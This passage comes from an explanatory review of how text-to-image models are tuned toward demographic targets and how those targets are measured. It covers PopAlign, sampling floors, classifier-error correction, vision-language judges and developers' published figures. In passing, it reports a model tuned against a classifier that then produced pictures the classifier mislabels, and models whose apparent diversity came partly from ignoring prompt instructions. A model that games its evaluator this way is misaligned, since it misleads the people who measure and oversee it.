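|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 8.60 | 0.663 |
| DAS | 10.06 | 0.059 |
| NegToMe | 6.30 | 0.885 |
| SatisDive | 9.39 | 0.555 |

SatisDive gives up some diversity to make the worst picture clearly better, while DAS produces four nearly identical pictures. Removing the incentive to exceed the floor isn't enough to prevent such similarity. When Zhai and colleagues capped the DAS reward at the floor on another model, SANA-1.6B, diversity rose only from 0.016 to 0.066.

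Diversity here means overall visual difference. A quality floor can change the shares of an attribute. If 60% of the pictures of men reach the floor but only 40% of the pictures of women do, an even mixture becomes 60% men and 40% women among the acceptable pictures. An operator with a target for gender would need to add that target as a condition on the batch.

### Preferences between sets

*PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) replaces the reward with comparisons. It adapts direct preference optimisation, which normally compares single outputs, to compare two sets of pictures for the same prompt. A balanced set can therefore be preferred even if no picture in it is better than those in the other set.

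Balanced sets rarely occur by chance. The image model SDXL produced six women in 100 pictures of a doctor and none in 100 pictures of an engineer. Li and colleagues therefore built the winning sets from prompts such as "female engineer" and "Asian male engineer", and took the losing sets from the plain prompt. A classifier removed unclear images, including many of astronauts whose helmets hid their faces. During training, both sets were captioned with the plain prompt.

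The pictures within a set are independent, so the set's probability is the product of theirs. This allowed Li and colleagues to replace the comparison of sets with a simpler loss that raises the probability of each picture from a winning set and lowers that of each picture from a losing set. The target enters only through the make-up of the winning sets, and nothing in the loss measures the model's current shares. Where training ends therefore depends on β, the strength of the penalty for leaving the original model. In an idealised version of the loss, the final odds of men to women are

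original odds × (odds in winning sets ÷ odds in losing sets)^(1/β)

When the losing sets are 94% men and the winning sets are 50% men, β = 1 gives an even split, β = 2 gives 80% men, and β = 0.5 gives 6% men. The loss used in practice scales β differently, but Li and colleagues also found that a larger value left more imbalance.

PopAlign lowered the gender discrepancy from 0.417 to 0.184, equivalent to a shift from roughly 80/20 to 63/37, and the race discrepancy from 0.666 to 0.258. Image quality stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on the winning pictures alone lowered the gender discrepancy only to 0.307 and the race discrepancy to 0.471, and agreement with the prompt dropped sharply. PopAlign's training took only 750 steps on four graphics cards, while Zhang and colleagues used 128 more powerful ones.

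Li and colleagues also tested an existing version of SDXL trained on human preferences between single pictures. Its gender discrepancy was 0.294, lower than the original model's 0.417, and its race discrepancy was almost unchanged. Preference training therefore doesn't always make the shares of an attribute less even, although it did for skin tone in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Whether the shares become more or less even depends on which pictures people preferred.

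## How to check that the target is met

The gender discrepancy of 0.184 for PopAlign, like the other results for these methods, is an estimate. Researchers generated a limited number of pictures and used a program to sort them into classes, and both steps add error. A model can therefore wrongly appear to meet or miss its target.

A check that allows for this has five steps:

1. Before generating anything, declare the attribute, its classes, the target shares, the prompts and the largest acceptable deviation.
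2. Generate a fixed number of pictures per prompt with the system that users will have, and keep all of them.
3. Classify every picture, count the ones the classifier cannot place, and label a random sample by hand.
4. Correct the shares for the classifier's known errors and compare them with the target, prompt by prompt.
5. State a range for each share as well as a single number.

The declaration has to come first because someone who picks the classes or the acceptable deviation afterwards can often find a version that passes. In the second step, "the system that users will have" includes any automatic rewriting of prompts, so a test that skips the rewriting measures a different system. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that a language model asked to expand neutral prompts frequently added words such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s".

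### Why a perfect model does not score zero

Suppose a model draws men and women with equal probability and a tester generates n pictures. The measured share of women, p̂, varies between tests with a standard deviation of √(0.5 · 0.5/n). The gap between the two shares is 2p̂ − 1, so its standard deviation is twice as large, 1/√n. For 60 pictures, that is 0.129.

The gap favours women as often as men, so it averages zero, but scores usually measure only its size. The average size of a normally distributed quantity centred on zero is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. A perfectly balanced model therefore has an expected score of 0.80 × 0.129, or about 0.10, which a reader could mistake for evidence of a 55/45 split.

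With more than two classes, it is easier to start from the squared distance. Each measured share has a variance of q_i(1 − q_i)/n when the model matches the target, so the expected sum of squared differences is

Σ q_i(1 − q_i)/n = (1 − Σ q_i²)/n

For four equal classes and 16 pictures, this is 0.75/16, or 0.047, and its square root is 0.22. This is the typical distance from equal shares in the skin-tone experiment by Zhang and colleagues if the model is perfect. (The plain average of the distances is slightly lower, about 0.20, because averaging before taking the square root gives more weight to large values.)

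Whether 0.22 is large depends on the number of classes. Teo and Cheung (2021) point out in *Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* that the largest possible distance from equal shares is 0.71 for two classes and 0.87 for four. They propose dividing each score by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, a perfect model with four classes would score about 0.25 through chance alone.

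Chance adds to the squared distance, so subtracting 0.22 from the measured distance would overcorrect. A better estimate comes from subtracting (1 − Σ p̂_i²)/(n − 1) from the squared distance and then taking the square root. For the batch with counts 10, 4, 1 and 1, the squared distance is 0.211 and the correction is 0.036. This leaves 0.175, so the distance falls only from 0.46 to 0.42. The correction matters most when a model is close to its target.

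Other measures, such as entropy or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, have their own floors. A tester can find each floor by drawing n labels from the target distribution, calculating the score, and repeating this several thousand times.

### How many pictures a check needs

Suppose the target is 50% women and the tester wants to notice a true share of 45%. A standard test reports a miss when the measured share is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%. To have an 80% chance of catching the miss, the tester needs

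n = (1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.45 · 0.55))² / 0.05²

which is about 780 pictures for a single prompt. Larger deviations are much easier to detect.

| True share | Pictures needed to tell it from 50% |
|---|---|
| 45% | 780 |
| 40% | 190 |
| 30% | 47 |

A test of this kind with 50 pictures per prompt, the number Nizam and Davis used, would detect a true share of 45% only about one time in ten. A sample that small can show that a model draws nearly all judges with light skin, but it can't confirm that a correction was precise.

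Failing to find a deviation doesn't prove that the target is met, since a test on ten pictures will rarely find one. Showing that the share lies between 45% and 55% requires the whole 95% confidence interval to fall inside those limits. A perfectly balanced model needs about 1,050 pictures for an 80% chance of passing.

Testing many prompts further increases the number of pictures needed. If each of 50 prompts has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a perfect model will fail two or three of them on average. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% per prompt avoids most of these failures, but it takes about 1,700 pictures per prompt, or 85,000 in all. A plan that needs fewer pictures is to test all prompts with small samples, pick the ones that look worst, and test those again with new pictures. The old pictures would exaggerate the problem, because those prompts looked worst partly by chance.

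Rare classes need care too. If a class never appears in 100 pictures, its true share could still be as high as 3%.

All these figures are for pictures generated independently. Quotas and batch guidance make the pictures within a batch depend on each other, so the tester should then treat each batch as one observation and measure how much the shares vary between batches.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

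More pictures reduce sampling error but leave classifier error untouched. Let a0 be the probability that a classifier correctly labels a picture of a woman, and a1 the same probability for a man. If the true share of women is p, the measured share is

m = p · a0 + (1 − p)(1 − a1)

The first term counts the women it recognises and the second counts the men it mistakes for women. Suppose a0 is 0.90, a1 is 0.98 and the model is perfectly balanced. The measured share is then 0.45 + 0.01, or 46%. To recover the true share, the tester solves the equation for p:

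p = (m − (1 − a1)) / (a0 + a1 − 1)

Here this gives 0.44/0.88, or 50%.

The same classifier would report 50% for a model whose true share is 54.5%. Someone comparing the two models would therefore choose the wrong one. The classifier would still correctly rank the models by the share of women in their output, since m rises with p, but it would not correctly rank them by how close they are to the target.

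When a classifier is equally accurate on both classes, its errors pull the measured share towards 50%. At 94% accuracy, if 10% of a model's images show women, the measured share is 14.8%. Teo and Cheung call a related pattern the "pinching effect". As a classifier gets worse, very biased models look fairer and perfectly fair ones look less fair.

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) compared the shares reported by automatic classifiers with close estimates of the true shares. They got these estimates by having people label about 9,000 pictures from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. In one test, on whether people had black hair, the more common class made up 64.3% of the pictures. Two classifiers had almost the same average accuracy, about 88%, but very different errors.

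| Accuracy on the common class | Accuracy on the other class | Measured share | Error relative to the true share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.9% | 88.5% | 59.9% | 6.84% | 64.1% |
| 83.4% | 91.6% | 56.6% | 11.98% | 64.4% |

The second classifier misses more of the common class and wrongly adds fewer pictures to it, so these errors cancel less. The average accuracy that papers usually report therefore isn't enough to judge a measured share. The errors in the table are relative to 64.3%, so they amount to 4.4 and 7.7 percentage points.

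The last column comes from CLEAM, the correction that Teo and colleagues propose. It averages the measured share over 30 batches of 400 pictures, then applies the formula above to that average and to both ends of the confidence interval. Across the two face generators, CLEAM reduced the average relative error from between 8% and 10% to about 1%. Teo and colleagues also note that some earlier papers reported fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, which is smaller than their own measured error of almost 5% with a 97% accurate gender classifier.

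Correction makes the interval wider, because dividing by a0 + a1 − 1 magnifies chance variation as well. In the example with 0.90 and 0.98, the tester needs 1.3 times as many pictures for the same precision. With 75% accuracy on both classes, the tester would need four times as many.

The bigger weakness is that the accuracies a0 and a1 have to be right for the pictures under test. Teo and colleagues measured them on real photographs and found that they carried over well to their generators. They may not carry over to a model that was tuned against a classifier and now produces pictures the classifier mislabels, as happened with one of Shen and colleagues' models. In that case, the tester should estimate both accuracies from hand-labelled pictures produced by the tuned model. With 200 such pictures of each gender, error in the estimates would shift the corrected share by a little over one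 percentage point in a typical case.

An operator who selects finished outputs can correct for classifier errors in advance. Jiang and colleagues suggest calculating what share of each label would produce the target share of each true class. Suppose 20% of the doctors a model generates are women, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of women and 98% of men. About 92% of the pictures labelled "woman" show women, as do 2.5% of those labelled "man". To return 50% women, the operator would need a set in which 53% of the pictures are labelled "woman". A target of 95% women would be impossible to meet, because even a set with only that label would contain about 8% men. These percentages depend on the source distribution, which the operator would have to estimate.

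### Vision-language models as judges

Recent tests often replace the trained classifier with a vision-language model, which answers written questions about a picture and can judge attributes for which nobody has trained a classifier. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to record features such as laptop colour or car body type in 8,000 pictures. A team member who had not worked on the labelling method checked 1,040 of the labels and agreed with 92.3%. Two other vision-language models gave similar patterns.

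This is good evidence that the labels are usable, but 92.3% is again an average. The correction requires the accuracy for each class, because an overall error rate of about 8% could shift a class's share by several points or hardly at all.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* reports that judges agreed on 82% of labels in one comparison and 91% in another. At 82% agreement, at least one judge was wrong on each of the remaining 18% of labels, and both may be wrong on some of the labels where they agreed. Onoda and colleagues tested their judge on labelled photographs, where it averaged 76.7% accuracy across five racial groups, compared with 80.5% for a dedicated face classifier. At this accuracy, the measured share of each group can be far off unless it is corrected for the judge's errors.

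A recalculation using only pictures on which three judges agreed gave a balance score of 0.284 for the original model and 0.695 after training, so uncertain labels can't explain the improvement. However, those pictures aren't a random sample. If judges disagree more often about Latino faces than about Black faces, the agreed set will contain too few Latino people.

Discarding difficult pictures causes the same problem. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark whose judge is a vision-language model trained on labelled faces, drops any picture for which the judge repeatedly fails to give a valid answer. Suppose a judge fails on 10% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men. A generator that produces equal numbers of women and men would then appear to produce 47.9% women. A tester should at least report how many pictures were discarded and for which prompts.

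In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), three people labelled the perceived gender of each picture. Whenever they were unsure or disagreed, the researchers generated a new picture until all three agreed. Some methods for changing shares produce faces that blend male and female features, and this check would hide that defect because it excludes ambiguous faces from the final set.

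### Perceived classes, race labels and skin tone

Even a perfect classifier can only measure perceived gender, not gender identity, so a target of 50% women means that viewers would see half of the people as women. Hand labels have the same limit, since they record what the annotators saw. Teo and colleagues add that human labels can be biased, and a classifier trained on them may inherit the bias.

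The mismatch is bigger when the target uses one attribute and the measurement uses another. Nizam and Davis take targets from statistics on race and ethnicity but measure skin tone. They consider skin tone directly visible, while race is socially constructed and hard to infer from appearance. They therefore calculate a distance from the target only when the target lists skin tones. For a racial target, they report only whether skin tones moved in the expected direction.

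This restraint is justified, because no fixed table converts race into skin tone or the reverse. OpenAI's 2025 addendum on GPT-4o's image generation reports both attributes for pictures of individuals. In these pictures, 19% of the people were classified as Black, but only 12% as having dark skin and none as having very dark skin. At least 7% of all the people, or more than a third of those classified as Black, must therefore have been classified as having medium or light skin. A target of 19% Black people would count as met, even though no one was classified as having very dark skin.

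Skin tone has measurement problems of its own. Nizam and Davis calculate an angle from the colour of the face:

angle = arctan((L − 50)/b)

L is lightness, b is the skin's yellowness, and a larger angle means lighter skin. If b is 18 and dimmer light lowers L from 65 to 58, the angle drops from 40 to 24 degrees, which puts the same face one class darker on the usual six-class scale. A model that places surgeons in bright rooms and cleaners in dark corridors would therefore seem to give them different skin tones even if their faces were the same.

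*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares the racial classes in generated pictures with public population data. It separately measures skin colour and how similar the pictures are to one another. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented people classified as white more than the other models tested did, and its skin tones were also lighter and more uniform.

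### What an average over prompts can hide

Pooling prompts lets opposite errors cancel, as with HiDream's nurses and surgeons. In Nizam and Davis's pictures from the unmodified model, the two darkest of the six skin types made up under 2% of people in high-prestige jobs, 18% in the middle group and over 48% in low-prestige jobs. The pooled share is about 23%, which is 10 points short of a one-third target. The high-prestige group is 31 points short of that target, and the low-prestige group is 15 points over.

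Calculating each group's error before averaging prevents this cancellation, but the average can still hide a failure. Nizam and Davis tested Fair Diffusion on the same jobs, and its average squared error was 0.086, compared with 0.129 for the unmodified model. Its error was only 0.009 in the middle group, but for low-prestige jobs the error rose from 0.087 to 0.170. A developer who looked only at the average would have approved a method that made the pictures of cleaners and farm workers less balanced.

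Sampling floors can help a reader work out how researchers calculated an error. Nizam and Davis report an error of 0.0002 for their own method, using DALL·E 2 and ten low-prestige jobs. With three classes and 50 independent pictures per job, even a perfect model would have an average error of 0.013 per job. Nizam and Davis therefore probably pooled the ten jobs before calculating the error, so differences between the jobs may have cancelled out.

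The choice of prompts can produce the same effect. Google's *Imagen 3* report warns that a test set with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female prompts can reward a biased model.

Combinations of attributes need to be counted separately. Smith and colleagues found that automated tests of combinations usually cover only gender and race, but Google's figures for Imagen 3 show why age matters too. Among pictures in which the classifier was confident about gender, 36% showed women. Of those women, 86% looked under 35, compared with 60% of the men. Women who looked 35 or over therefore made up only 5% of the people, while men who looked that age made up 26%. If age had been unrelated to gender, those women would have made up 11%.

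Joint tests need many pictures because each combination of attributes makes up a small share of the output. With 16 equally likely combinations, measuring one share to within two percentage points takes about 560 pictures. Classification errors also accumulate, so a classifier that is right 95% of the time on each of three attributes, independently, gets all three right only 86% of the time.

A model that passes on its test prompts may fail on others, so a tester should include professions left out of training and vary the wording. After correcting for classifier error, Teo and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produced 23% women for "a photo with the face of one person" and 55% for "a photo with the face of a person". The prompts are also a sample, so generalising beyond them adds error. With 140 professions and 100 pictures of each, the overall share has a sampling error of about 0.4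 percentage points for those professions. If the true shares differ between professions with a standard deviation of 30 points, the error for professions in general is about 2.5 points.

Finally, a tester should also check whether the pictures match the prompt, because a model can produce the right shares by ignoring instructions. Choi and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL and Imagen 4 seemed to produce more varied objects than other models. But Stable Diffusion XL had ignored instructions such as "one product only, no people" in 56.4% of its pictures, and Imagen 4 in 22.2%.

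### What developers publish

For Google's 2024 report on *Imagen 3*, a team separate from the developers generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions and classified the perceived gender, age and skin tone of the people in them. The share of women rose from 30% with Imagen 2 to 36% with Imagen 3, and the share of people with one of the two darkest tones on a ten-tone scale rose from 0% to 0.3%.

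In a second test, the development team used general prompts about people. The share of prompts for which every picture showed the same gender fell from 50% to 15.5%. For skin tone, the share fell from 26% to 20%, and for age, from 36% to 26%. The report doesn't give the number of pictures per prompt, although the result depends on it. A prompt that yields 95% men will give only men in 60% of samples of ten pictures, but in less than 1% of samples of a hundred.

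OpenAI's 2025 addendum reports a similar measure and gives the sample size, 20 pictures per prompt. GPT-4o's image generator produced more than one gender for 46% of prompts about one person, compared with 35% for DALL·E 3. For the other 54% of prompts, all 20 of GPT-4o's pictures therefore showed the same gender.

The addendum also gives an overall split of 79% men and 21% women, and an entropy of 0.27 on a scale where 1 means equal shares. A 79/21 split has an entropy of 0.74, so 0.27 must be an average over prompts, and a typical prompt must be far more one-sided than the overall split. If both figures come from the same pictures, even the prompts that produced both genders average an entropy of about 0.59, the same as an 86/14 split.

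An outsider can check this kind of arithmetic but not the measurements behind it. OpenAI gives a few example prompts, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", but not the full list, the number of prompts, the results for each prompt or the accuracy of its classifiers. A footnote also says that OpenAI scaled all the shares to total 100%, but the shares for DALL·E 3's pictures of groups, 61% men and 35% women, total 96%.

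An independent test can contradict the developer's own. OpenAI found that 86% of DALL·E 3's pictures of individuals showed men, while Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL·E favoured women. They noticed that OpenAI's system was changing their prompts, which may explain their result. The two tests also used different prompts, and possibly different versions of the system, so both could be right. Hammad and Sowah also observed that Meta's Emu used information about the user when it generated pictures through WhatsApp. An auditor who uses a single account may therefore measure gender shares that differ from those other users get.

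OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its card for Images 2.5 have no such figures, but they show that the company can report measurements carefully. For harmful content, the first card gives the number of test images and bases each label on ten automated judgements. The second compares models with significance tests and warns that automatic labels may contain errors.

For outsiders to verify demographic figures in the same way, a developer would need to publish the prompts, the target or acceptable range, the number of pictures in each class for each prompt, the number discarded, and the classifier's accuracy for each class on the model's own pictures. Developers can train on published prompts, which is why Google keeps its release tests secret from its development team. A developer could publish each set of prompts after retiring it, which would let outsiders repeat the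 test for as long as the old model remains available.
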